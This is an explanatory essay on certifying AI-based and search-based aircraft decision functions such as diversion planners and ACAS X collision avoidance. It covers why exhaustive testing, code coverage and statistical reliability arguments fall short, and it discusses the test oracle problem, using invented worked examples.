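# Verifying AI-based decision functions in aircraft: what testing cannot cover and what verification can establish

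## How aircraft decision functions search for an answer, and what certification asks of them

A decision function is aircraft software that selects an action or a plan for the aircraft, such as an airport to divert to after a failure, a route around closed airspace, or a climb or turn away from other traffic. Separate software handles sensing and moves the controls. Many decision functions are search-based, meaning that they find an answer by generating and comparing candidate solutions, either in flight or in a long computation beforehand. Before an aviation authority approves such software for a passenger aircraft, the manufacturer must verify it by producing evidence that it meets its requirements. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union.

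The evidence is hard to produce for search-based software. The function can usually encounter far too many situations to test one by one. Experts who examine an answer often cannot tell whether it is right, let alone whether a better one existed. The severity of these problems depends on how the software arrives at its answers.

### A planner that searches in flight

A planner is a search-based program that returns a sequence of actions leading from the present state to a goal. Planning a diversion is an obvious use. In *Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues imagine a virtual co-pilot that, after an engine failure, works out ceiling and range and suggests alternate airports while the human pilot gets the aircraft under control. The following invented example uses small numbers to show how a planner works.

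A twin-engined aircraft loses an engine. On the other engine, its airspeed is 240 knots, and the wind is 60 knots from the west. It has fuel for 40 minutes, excluding a reserve, and needs 1,800 metres of runway. Airport A is 40 nautical miles away but has a runway of only 1,400 metres. Airport B is 81 miles to the north-west, into the wind, and airport C is 146 miles to the east, with the wind behind. Both have long runways, but a block of closed airspace lies across the straight line to B. The planner searches within a planning model, which consists of these facts and the rules for moving between named points on the map.

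The runway rule eliminates A immediately. The model gives three waypoints towards B and C: P, halfway along the straight line to B; R, north of the closed block; and Q, on the way to C. With wind included, the aircraft reaches P in 13 minutes, Q in 14 and R in 19.

A best-first search keeps a list of partial routes and always extends the one with the lowest estimated total flying time, f = g + h, where g is the flying time to the end of the partial route and h is an estimate of the time still to fly. Here h is the time to fly straight to the nearest airport with enough runway, accounting for wind but ignoring closed airspace. No permitted route can be quicker than the straight line, so h is never greater than the actual time remaining.

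| Step | Route | g (min) | h (min) | f (min) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start, P | 13 | 13 | 26 | Keep |
| 1 | Start, Q | 14 | 16 | 30 | Keep |
| 1 | Start, R | 19 | 15 | 34 | Keep |
| 2 | Start, P, B | 26 | 0 | 26 | Discard: crosses closed airspace |
| 2 | Start, P, R | 23 | 15 | 38 | Discard: a route to R in 19 minutes is on the list |
| 3 | Start, Q, C | 30 | 0 | 30 | Keep: complete route |
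| 3 | Start, Q, R | 53 | 15 | 68 | Discard: more than 40 minutes of fuel |
| 4 | Start, Q, C | 30 | 0 | 30 | Return as the answer |

At step 4, only two entries remain on the list: the complete route to C at 30 minutes and the partial route to R at 34. Since h never overstates the remaining time, every route through R takes at least 34 minutes, so the planner can stop without working out the leg from R to B. This method is called A* ("A star"). It guarantees that no better route exists, but only within the planning model. If the model's wind data is an hour old, the planner returns the best route for that wind, which may not be the best route for the current wind.

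Small changes in the situation can produce a very different answer. If the closed block reopens, the same program sends the aircraft west to B, a 26-minute flight. If the block stays closed and the aircraft has only 28 minutes of fuel, the program finds no route.

*Model-Based On-Board Decision Making for Autonomous Aircraft*, by researchers from NASA and Vanderbilt University among others, presents a planner that searches differently. Called Decision Maker, it builds contingency plans for an unmanned aircraft from data on its state of health. The plans have to be safe to execute and should disturb the mission as little as possible. Decision Maker uses backtracking search, which follows one line of actions until it breaks a rule, then returns to the last open choice and tries the next option. In the diversion above, a simple backtracking planner that tried P first and stopped at the first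 permissible plan would return the route through P and R to B, which takes 38 minutes. That is eight minutes longer on a single engine than the best route, and the difference can't be seen from the plan alone.

### A table computed before the flight

Collision avoidance leaves only seconds to act, so the newest system does its search in advance, on the ground. A computer calculates how good each action would be in millions of situations, and the aircraft carries the results as a lookup table.

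The older system, TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which all large passenger and cargo aircraft must carry, runs on hand-written rules. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how they work. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines. If the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance are both small, it models a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds. It chooses the direction that gives more separation, then looks for the gentlest vertical rate that gives enough. Radar recordings show that pilots do not always react as the model assumes. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, one crew obeyed TCAS and descended, while the other descended on an air traffic controller's instructions, against its own TCAS advisory. Reversing the first crew's advisory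 would have prevented the collision, but the rules did not allow it.

Engineers later patched that case. Kochenderfer and his co-authors, who worked on the replacement at Lincoln Laboratory for the FAA, argued that patches would not fix the underlying weakness, the assumption of one predictable future. The replacement, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), starts from a Markov decision process, a model with a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a cost or reward for each transition. In ACAS X the states describe the positions and velocities of the aircraft, and an adequate model may need 10 million of them. The actions are the advisories to the pilot. The model assigns a large cost to a near mid-air collision and a small cost to issuing an advisory, reversing it or demanding a steeper climb. The task is to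 find, for every state, the action with the lowest expected total cost.

Dynamic programming solves it by working backwards from closest approach. A toy version, again with invented numbers, divides relative altitude into bands and time into steps. The penalty is 100 for being in the intruder's band at closest approach and 1 for each step with an advisory. Without an advisory, the aircraft stays in its band with probability 0.8 and drifts one band up or down with probability 0.1 each. With a climb advisory, it rises one band with probability 0.8, rises two with probability 0.1, and stays in its band with probability 0.1 because some pilots react late. A descend advisory has the same probabilities in the opposite direction.

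When an aircraft is level with the intruder one step before closest approach, doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.8 × 100 = 80. Climbing and descending each have an expected cost of 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 11, so the computer enters 11 as the value of that state and stores either advisory. For an aircraft one band above the intruder, doing nothing has an expected cost of 10, because the aircraft may drift down into the intruder, while climbing has an expected cost of 1. Two bands above, doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.

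The computer then goes back one more step, using the values just computed in place of the collision costs. For an aircraft level with the intruder, doing nothing costs 0.8 × 11 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.0, and climbing costs 1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 11 = 2.9. An early advisory has a lower cost than a late one, although nobody wrote a rule saying so. The computer repeats the calculation, column by column, until it has a value for every action in every state. Each value already includes the consequences of every later choice, so the computer does not need to list trajectories one by one. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, their model has more possible trajectories than there are particles in the universe, but the optimisation took about 10 minutes on one thread of a desktop computer and filled about 300 megabytes.

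The system has little left to compute in flight. Once a second, it takes new sensor measurements and converts them into a probability distribution over states, because the sensors are too noisy to rely on a single state. It then looks up the action that scores best across that distribution. The system can be updated by loading a new table, without changing the code.

ACAS X is now a family of systems. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a page from a computing centre in Massachusetts, lists Xa for commercial aircraft, Xu for large unmanned aircraft, sXu for small ones, and Xr for helicopters and urban air mobility. The page also describes the family as using machine learning, which is misleading for the tables, because they come from optimisation against a written model, with no training on examples. Xa has gone furthest with regulators. According to FAA slides, the agency's equipment standard for Xa took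 effect in February 2020, and the agency stopped accepting new applications under the TCAS II standard in March 2022. The International Federation of Airworthiness says Xa entered the worldwide rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization in November 2022. EUROCAE's *ED-256A* (2023), the current European performance standard, covers Xa and Xo, a variant for special operations. So regulators have already accepted a decision function whose logic nobody wrote by hand, provided the search finishes on the ground and everyone can inspect the result.

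### A neural network trained to reproduce the table

Size is the weakness of tables. ACAS Xu can advise turns as well as climbs and descents, and Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe what its table for turns has to hold. Seven variables define a situation:

- the distance to the intruder
- the direction in which the intruder lies
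- the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The system can issue five advisories: clear of conflict, or a left or right turn at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The table stores a score, usually written Q, for each combination of situation and advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the highest Q.

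Dynamic programming over these variables produces a table of hundreds of gigabytes. The developers thinned the grid by a factor of 180, removing points where the scores vary smoothly, but the table still had 120 million grid points and 600 million numbers, which take up more than 2 gigabytes. Older avionics computers have perhaps 120 megabytes available for such a table. Newer ones have more memory, but still too little. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites 512 megabytes for the latest variants of one flight management computer. Julian and colleagues point out that certifying a new aircraft computer is slow and expensive, so it is better to fit the software to the old one than to install one with more memory.

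They trained a neural network to imitate the table. The network passes the seven inputs through layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds up the products and replaces negative sums with zero. The final layer gives the five scores. Training adjusts the weights until the scores come close to those in the table. The aircraft then carries only the weights, which take up 2.4 megabytes, about a thousandth of the table's size.

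But a network whose scores are close to the table's can still choose a different advisory. Suppose the table gives a weak left turn −3.0 and a strong left turn −3.2. A network that returns −3.15 and −3.05 is off by 0.15 on each, yet it picks the wrong turn. Julian and colleagues therefore changed the penalty used in training. The new penalty is larger when the network scores the best advisory too low or one of the other four too high, so the remaining errors tend to preserve the order of the scores. In states where the table's advisory was a turn, the network matched it 72 to 74 percent of the time with the ordinary penalty and 90 to 94 percent with the new one.

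In that comparison, the advisories differed in 6 to 10 percent of those states, though further tuning brought the scores closer. The difference need not be harmful. Over millions of simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and operation and slightly worse on one. Its developers attributed this to smoothing, since the network is continuous while the table jumps from one grid point to the next. Still, what an engineer has established about the table entry by entry does not carry over to the network, because nobody has listed the states where the two differ.

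Research on these networks often uses open-source stand-ins called HCAS and VCAS, for horizontal and vertical avoidance, modelled on early prototypes of Xu and Xa. Christensen and colleagues note that the state spaces of the full specifications are up to four orders of magnitude larger, so a result for the stand-ins may not hold at full scale. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes saving memory by storing the table as a graph of yes-or-no tests instead of using a neural network.

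### Severity, probability and assurance level

Certification starts from the harm a failure could cause. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes the sequence. The manufacturer specifies the aircraft's functions and allocates them to systems. Safety engineers, following a guideline called ARP4761A, identify the ways each function can fail, grade each of these failure conditions by its effect, and set a maximum probability per flight hour that the design must meet. A second guideline, ARP4754B, governs development of the whole system, and separate standards cover its components, DO-178C for software and DO-254 for complex hardware.

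Under FAA and EASA advisory material for large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure condition, which would normally mean many deaths and the loss of the aircraft, must have an average probability on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour or less. The severity of the failure condition also determines the design assurance level, a letter from A to E that sets how much development and verification evidence the manufacturer must produce.

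| Severity of the failure condition | Probability per flight hour, at most about | Usual assurance level | Code that tests must exercise under DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | Every statement and decision outcome, and every condition shown to matter by itself |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | Every statement and decision outcome |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | Every statement |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D | No coverage requirement |
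| No safety effect | No limit | E | DO-178C sets no objectives |

The level depends on the use as much as on the program. Luettig and colleagues assess a small learned system that recognises which device, such as a lamp, is plugged into an aircraft computer. If it fails to detect any device in the cabin lighting, the failure has no safety effect, because the emergency lighting suffices. The same failure in the emergency lighting is hazardous, and mistaking another device for a lamp could start a fire, which is catastrophic. They assign level D to the use in cabin lighting and level A to the use in emergency lighting. A diversion planner would presumably need a lower level if it only makes suggestions that a pilot has time to check, and a higher one if the aircraft flies the plan by itself.

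The probabilities in the table apply to failure conditions of the system, so they do not mean that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. Engineers can calculate such probabilities for hardware because parts wear out at measurable rates. Software does not wear out. A faulty line of code produces the same wrong output every time the same circumstances recur, and how often they recur depends on how the aircraft is used. DO-178C states that developing software to a given level does not assign it a failure rate, and that the safety assessment cannot use the level as if it were one. The level indicates how much work went into finding errors, but the standard gives no figure for how many remain.

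### What DO-178C asks for, and where it stops fitting

Much of that work is testing against requirements. One requirement for the diversion planner might be that the software shall never return a route to an airport whose runway is shorter than the landing distance. Testers would then write cases in which the runway length is well above the limit, just above it, just below it, or missing from the database. Traceability links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. It also links code back to requirements, which makes it easier to find code that has no requirement.

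Structural coverage is a check on the tests. While the requirements-based tests run, a tool records which parts of the code they execute. If no test reaches a piece of code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there. Level A also requires modified condition/decision coverage, which means the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the planner accepts a route if the runway is long enough, the fuel is sufficient and the airspace is open. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough: one with all three conditions true, and one for each condition made false while the others stay true.

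These demands are sensible for software whose behaviour lies in its branches, but they are much weaker for search. The single diversion worked out above runs every rule the planner uses to discard a route: short runway, closed airspace, slower duplicate, too little fuel. A handful of such cases could cover the whole program while testing only a handful of the situations the planner could face. With a lookup table, the code that reads the entries is short and simple, and the 600 million numbers that decide what the aircraft does are data. A neural network repeats the same few multiplications and additions whether its weights are good or bad. Luettig and colleagues list behaviour specified by data, and the limits of verification by code inspection, among the reasons why present standards do not apply directly to machine learning.

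Certification specialists noticed the difficulty long before neural networks became popular. Schweiger and colleagues describe "AI-based pilots" that engineers flight-tested in the 1990s. These systems performed well and were deterministic, meaning that the same input always gave the same output. Reviewers still judged them hard to certify, partly because the input space was large and partly because the development process lacked intermediate documents and approved tools.

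Current certification processes assume that correct behaviour "must be completely specified and verified prior to operation", according to *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015). That study, which Rockwell Collins and SIFT carried out for NASA, reviewed intelligent and adaptive algorithms for civil aviation and looked for the certification gaps in each approach. Another study for NASA, the *Final Report* on regulatory considerations for adaptive systems, traces part of the difficulty to DO-178B and DO-178C, whose requirements-based testing assumes that software does not adapt. A later NASA presentation, *R and D on Complex Autonomous Systems Assurance*, contrasts the established path for traditional software with AI-enabled systems, for which it was "not clear if a path exists". Regulators have since begun to write guidance for AI.

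Adaptation is only part of the mismatch, and for most decision functions the smaller part. The diversion planner runs the same code on every flight, and neither the ACAS X table nor a network with frozen weights changes after delivery, so all of them could in principle be verified before operation. The demand for a complete specification is harder to meet. A network trained on a table can at least be checked against it, entry by entry. The planner's requirement, "return the fastest route that satisfies the fuel, runway and airspace rules", is clear and covers every case, but it does not include the correct route for any particular engine failure, so a tester has to solve the search problem again to find it.

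## Why the cases cannot all be tested

Suppose a tester already had the right answer to every case. There would still be too many cases to run.

### Counting the inputs

The input space is the set of all situations that the function can meet. It is easy to confuse with the set of candidate solutions that a search-based function looks through within a single situation. In the diversion example, a situation is one combination of position, wind, fuel, runways and closures, and the candidates are the routes. With ten waypoints instead of three, there would be nearly ten million ways to visit some or all of them in some order, and a good search rules out most of these without examining them. However efficient the search is, each run tests the planner in only one situation.

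The ACAS Xu table for turns takes seven variables as input. If a tester divides each into 100 levels, there are 100⁷, or 10¹⁴, situations. One computer running a million tests a second would need about three years to test them all, and a thousand such computers would need 28 hours. But the tester chose the 100 levels, and a variable stored as a 32-bit number has about four billion possible values. One computer could test every value of one such variable in 72 minutes, but would need 585,000 years to test every combination of two.

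A planner has too many possible combinations of inputs to test them all. Fifty airports, each open or closed, give 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵. Adding a coarse description of the aircraft's state (10,000 positions, 100 fuel levels and 360 wind conditions) brings the total to about 4 × 10²³. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 13 billion years, and few planners run that fast.

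Testers have to group inputs that should lead to the same decision and test only some cases from each group. For example, the closure of an airport 2,000 miles away should make no difference to an aircraft with 40 minutes of fuel, so one test could stand for all the cases that differ only in such closures. But this grouping assumes that the program ignores what it ought to ignore, and a faulty program might not.

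These counts also treat each decision as a separate case, but a collision avoidance system makes one every second, and each depends partly on the advisory before it. Whether two aircraft collide depends on the closed loop, meaning how the decision function, the aircraft's motion and the other traffic interact over time. If an intruder can climb, descend or hold its altitude each second for 30 seconds, there are 3³⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁴, possible histories from every starting situation. Software that keeps learning in flight is even harder to test, because its output for a given input depends on all the inputs it has received since delivery. Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study for the FAA, describe the behaviour of such systems as potentially less predictable than that of traditional avionics.

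The US Air Force had reached the same conclusion about its unmanned aircraft. In *Safety Certification Challenges for Future Air Force Systems*, a presentation from the Air Force Research Laboratory, Hoffman (2009) called exhaustive testing "not feasible or affordable" and expected that better test automation would not save enough hours. He proposed relying more on analysis before flight and monitoring during it.

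### What lies between two tests

Testers of ordinary flight controls have never run every input either. They test some points and trust the region between them, which is reasonable for a smooth control law. For example, a law might move the elevator in response to an error in pitch, and tests might show that it commands 1.0 degree of elevator for an error of 2 degrees and 1.5 degrees for an error of 3. If an analysis of the code shows that the command never falls as the error grows, the two tests establish that every error between 2 and 3 degrees produces a command between 1.0 and 1.5 degrees. Bishop, Bloomfield and Cyra (2013) combine testing and analysis in this way for continuous functions that only rise or only fall. They point out that without the analysis, a test result applies only to the values tested.

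A planner chooses among separate plans, with no intermediate option between flying to B and flying to C. In the diversion example, with a wind of 60 knots from the west, the planner sends the aircraft east to C. As the wind drops, C takes longer to reach and B takes less time. At 45 knots, the route to C takes 31.5 minutes and the route around the closed block to B takes 32.1, so the planner still chooses C. At 40 knots, C takes 32.1 minutes and B takes 31.6, so the planner sends the aircraft north-west to B, although the flying time of the best route has changed by only 0.1 minutes.

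Near the switching point the two plans are almost equally good, so the switch itself does no harm. But tests on one side of it do not check the plan chosen on the other. If the database holds the wrong runway length for B, every test with a wind of 45 to 60 knots can still pass. The tester also cannot find the switching point once and then test on both sides of it, because it moves with the aircraft's position and with every closure. Limits on what is permissible also produce jumps, with more serious consequences. For example, slightly too little fuel can leave the planner with no route.

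Lookup tables and neural networks switch in the same way, because the advice flips wherever the scores of two advisories cross.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) made discontinuity part of a wider argument about software. An engineer can test a beam with a heavier load than it will carry in service and infer that it will hold lighter ones. Software generally has no comparable measure of stress, because its failures come from particular combinations of events that are not obvious beforehand. Likewise, a planner's worst case might be a moderate wind with one particular pair of airports closed, rather than the strongest wind or the lowest fuel.

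### What code coverage leaves out

Structural coverage, the DO-178C check on which parts of the code the tests have run, does little to close these gaps. The diversion planner's best-first search repeats one short loop, and each pass either keeps a route or discards it for one of four reasons. The worked diversion alone produced all five outcomes. A search that examines 20 partial routes has up to 5²⁰ (about 10¹⁴) possible sequences of outcomes. Geography rules out many of them, but the plan depends on which sequence occurs, and structural coverage does not require the tests to run any particular sequence.

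Tests can achieve full coverage and still miss a fault, as a common programming mistake shows. The planner should stop only when a complete route reaches the top of its list. Suppose a programmer instead makes it stop as soon as it finds any complete route. In the worked diversion, the faulty program still returns the correct 30-minute route to C, so the test passes. The test has also run the stopping rule with both results, "stop" and "carry on".

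Suppose that the arrival procedure at C adds five minutes. The route to C then takes 35 minutes, and the route through R to B takes 34. The correct program puts C on the list, extends the route through R because it could still be quicker, and returns B. The faulty program returns C, and every line of code it runs was already run in the first test. Its plan is one minute slower here, but the same mistake could add far more time on a larger map, and the plan would still obey every rule about fuel, runways and airspace.

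Code coverage tells us even less about a table. If one of the 600 million numbers is wrong, coverage of the code that reads them stays at 100 percent, and only a test that uses that entry can reveal the error. Testing every entry is feasible for some tables, but full code coverage does not require it.

### How long failure-free testing takes

When testers cannot run every case, they can run a random sample and use statistics to put an upper bound on how often the software fails. The only randomness is in which inputs the software receives.

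Let p be the failure rate per hour that the tester wants to rule out, and assume that it stays constant and that each hour is independent of the others. Software with that failure rate gets through one hour without failing with probability 1 − p, and through t hours with probability (1 − p)ᵗ, which for small p is very close to e⁻ᵖᵗ. Software with a higher rate is less likely still to get through. The tester wants the chance of passing such bad software to be no more than some small number α, which is 0.05 for 95 percent confidence. Setting e⁻ᵖᵗ = α and solving for t gives

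t = ln(1/α) / p

For α = 0.05, ln(1/α) is almost exactly 3, so the tester needs about 3/p hours without a single failure.

| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Length of the test on one system |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 125 days |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

The last row applies to catastrophic failure conditions. One failure during testing raises the required test time from 3/p to about 4.7/p hours, provided that nobody changes the software. If the engineers correct the fault, they have a new program and, strictly speaking, the count of test hours restarts at zero.

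Simulation could shorten the testing time. A thousand simulators running at 100 times real time would complete 3 billion hours in about 3.4 years. The reliability claim would then depend on the simulator, which cannot reveal faults that only real sensors or real pilots trigger. It would also depend on the mix of situations simulated, because a failure rate applies to software in a particular use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. Suppose a planner's only fault appears when both nearby airports are closed. If that happens ten times as often in service as in the simulated mix, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate, and running more hours with the same mix will not correct the error.

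### Two arguments that the number is out of reach

In 1993, two pairs of researchers worked through the ways around this arithmetic and concluded that none of them was enough.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center used a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter per hour than the last row above. A single system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

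Butler and Finelli then considered reliability growth models, which use the record of faults found and corrected to predict the failure rate of the corrected program. One program in an earlier experiment had failed on 98 percent of inputs at first and on 0.08 percent after five corrections. They extended that trend to the failure rate required of a system that handles ten inputs a second. The engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last would take 340,000 years. The model saves almost no testing time, because each remaining fault causes failures less often than the one before.

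Redundancy could make failures much rarer if separately written versions of a program failed independently, but testing cannot establish independence at the failure rates that matter. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, each version fails on one input in a million, and the system takes a majority vote. If the versions fail independently, the system should fail on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If these failed independently, shared failures would occur at a rate of around 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true rate were a thousand times higher, a 100-year test would still most likely show no shared failures.

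Littlewood and Strigini asked how much confidence a good record and strong prior evidence can add. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief and revises it using data. If the observer starts out ignorant, in a sense they define, and then sees a system run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it survives another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the probability of surviving another 1,000 is therefore one half, and the probability of surviving another million is about one in a thousand.

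An observer with good reason to trust the developers can be more confident in the software, but most of that confidence comes from the trust rather than from testing. In one example, the observer wants at least an even chance that the software will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the probability reaches 0.5 only if the observer had already put it at 0.458 or higher.

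The prior confidence must itself be supported by evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini examined where that evidence might come from. If a development method has succeeded on all of n earlier projects, an observer who began with no view would give it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding on the next. Ten successes out of ten give a probability of 92 percent, but this assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody has a way to measure that resemblance. A mathematical proof can contain errors, and it applies to a formal description of the system, which may not match the aircraft. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but Littlewood and Strigini judged the gain modest compared with a gap of several orders of magnitude.

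Littlewood and Strigini did not think the requirement was absurd. If a critical system fails at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has roughly a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They objected that regulators set this number and then certified software on other grounds. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, left out software error probabilities because its drafters had examined methods of estimating them and judged that none gave enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini preferred to design the surrounding system so that no single piece of complex software has to be that reliable. They cited British nuclear guidelines that do not allow anyone to assume safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

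### Replies to the two arguments

The replies mostly accept the arithmetic but dispute what follows from it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, disagreed with two groups. One group held that putting probabilities on design faults wastes effort and invites self-deception. The other used the 1993 arithmetic to defend DO-178B, arguing that a standard should not require 10⁻⁹ if nobody can demonstrate it. Littlewood and Strigini answered that engineers cannot say which set of practices gives better assurance without some estimate of how often the systems that pass will fail. That seems right, though the estimate may be too imprecise to help much.

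They also denied having set a fixed ceiling, although other writers had credited them with limits such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. They said that the reliability that can be shown depends on the system and the evidence. Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, but that measuring it is unlikely to be practical in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and a developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

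Testing may be more feasible for a diversion planner than for a flight control system. Butler and Finelli conceded that software that runs rarely and quickly needs far less test time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, their estimate of 1.1 million years falls to 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day, and to 16 days for one that receives one input a month. They treated such systems as outside their subject, which was real-time control.

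Suppose an aircraft needs its diversion planner once in 10,000 flight hours. A limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour then becomes 10⁻⁵ per diversion, and the formula requires 300,000 simulated diversions without a failure. At one second each, they take three and a half days. But a person or program must also judge whether each answer is right, and an expert who needs an hour per answer would take about 150 working years. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt had shifted to the test equipment and the test oracle, which is whatever decides whether an output is correct.

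Other work tries to draw stronger conclusions from partial confidence. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an expert who makes a claim without being certain of it. If the expert is 99 percent sure that the software fails less than once in 100,000 demands, the remaining 1 percent could, in the worst case, cover software that always fails, so the cautious estimate is about one failure in 100 demands. Supporting a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ per demand this way requires doubt smaller than 10⁻⁵, which few experts could justify.

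*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a way to get high confidence from the design of the system. In one design, a complex channel works beside a channel so simple that it may contain no faults. If the complex channel fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is one chance in 100 that the simple one is imperfect, the system fails at most about once in a million demands. Multiplying these figures does not require the assumption that Butler and Finelli attacked, that the channels fail independently, because a perfect channel never fails. The assessor's doubts about the two channels may still be linked, and somebody has to justify the one-in-100 figure. For a planner, the approach also depends on whether such a simple channel can do anything useful when the planner is wrong.

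### Functions small enough to test completely

Some functions have so few inputs and internal states that every case can be tested. Suppose a function decides which electrical loads to switch off after a generator failure, using ten on-off signals and a stored record of which of eight modes it is in. It has 2¹⁰ × 8 = 8,192 combinations of input and internal state. The tester has to include the internal states because the same ten signals can require different actions in different modes. A computer can run all the combinations in under a second, and the result doesn't depend on statistics or on assumptions about untested cases.

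Schweiger and colleagues give such functions a place in their 2021 classification, which sorts AI applications in avionics by how close they are to certification:

| Readiness | Kind of application |
|---|---|
| Ready | A failure has no safety effect (level E) |
| Ready | The function is fully testable, and the developers follow DO-178C |
| Ready | A monitor and a backup, both certifiable by present methods, contain the function |
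| Almost ready | The function is small enough for formal verification, and engineers can state complete conditions for it |
| Not ready | The input is intractable, and no monitor and backup can contain the function |
| Not ready | The function learns in flight, and no monitor and backup can contain it |

"Fully testable" means that a computer can feasibly test every input and state. Machine learning can meet this definition if the system restricts its inputs to certain values at run time. A developer could therefore make a neural network fully testable by rounding the inputs before they reach the network. Seven variables with ten levels each give ten million cases, which take ten seconds to test at a million tests a second. However, rounding loses detail, so two intruders at noticeably different distances would give the network the same inputs.

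The classification is the judgement of engineers from Airbus, the German Aerospace Center and other organisations, and has no regulatory authority. They also suggest that complex functions may one day become measurable, either by using massive computing power with approved simulators or by running the software in service for long periods without letting it control anything. Both methods would add hours of evidence, but both would still need a way to check whether each output is correct, and so does complete testing. For the load-switching function, a person who took a minute to work out each correct output would need about 137 hours for the 8,192 cases.

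## Why experts often cannot tell whether an answer is right

A person with enough patience can work out every correct output of the load-switching function, but often nobody can do so for a diversion planner. Software engineers call this difficulty the test oracle problem.

Elaine Weyuker described this problem in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982). She called a program non-testable if no oracle (a means of deciding whether its output is correct) exists, or if using one would take too much effort in practice. People write some of these programs to find answers they do not already have. Weyuker also pointed out that a tester can often recognise a wrong output without knowing the right one. For example, a tester can reject a diversion time of minus five minutes, but may not notice a wrong time that looks reasonable.

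*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, sorts oracles by what they use to judge whether an output is right. A specified oracle compares the output with a written specification. A derived oracle uses other information, such as the output of an earlier version. An implicit oracle catches behaviour that is wrong in almost any program, such as a crash. If none of these works, a person has to judge the output.

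A crash detector cannot detect a slow route, and an earlier version of the planner may contain the same fault as the new one. A specification does not supply the correct route. It can also leave out something important, because formal specification relies on abstraction, according to a reference entry on test oracles from EPFL, a Swiss technical university. A person, usually a pilot or an engineer, therefore has to judge whether the route is right.

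### Four claims about a plan

In the diversion example, the planner's answer was to fly through Q to C in 30 minutes. That answer is correct only if the plan obeys the rules, it reaches the goal, and no better plan exists. When the aircraft had only 28 minutes of fuel, the planner found no route, which is correct only if no plan exists.

A pilot can check in a few minutes that the plan obeys the rules. The runway at C is long enough, neither leg crosses the closed block, and the flight takes 30 minutes with 40 minutes of fuel on board. The flying time is easy to check roughly. With a 60-knot tailwind, the aircraft covers five miles a minute, so 146 miles take about 29 minutes, and the slight bend at Q accounts for the rest. The work of checking grows only with the length of the plan.

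Confirming that the plan reaches the goal is just as easy on the map, because the last leg ends at C. It is harder when the result depends on chance. In the toy collision table, an aircraft level with the intruder one step before closest approach is advised to climb or descend. That is the best advice available, but one time in ten the aircraft still ends up in the intruder's band. An expert who saw only one of those failures might conclude that the advice was wrong. Judging the advice requires knowing the probabilities, and a single encounter provides little evidence of them.

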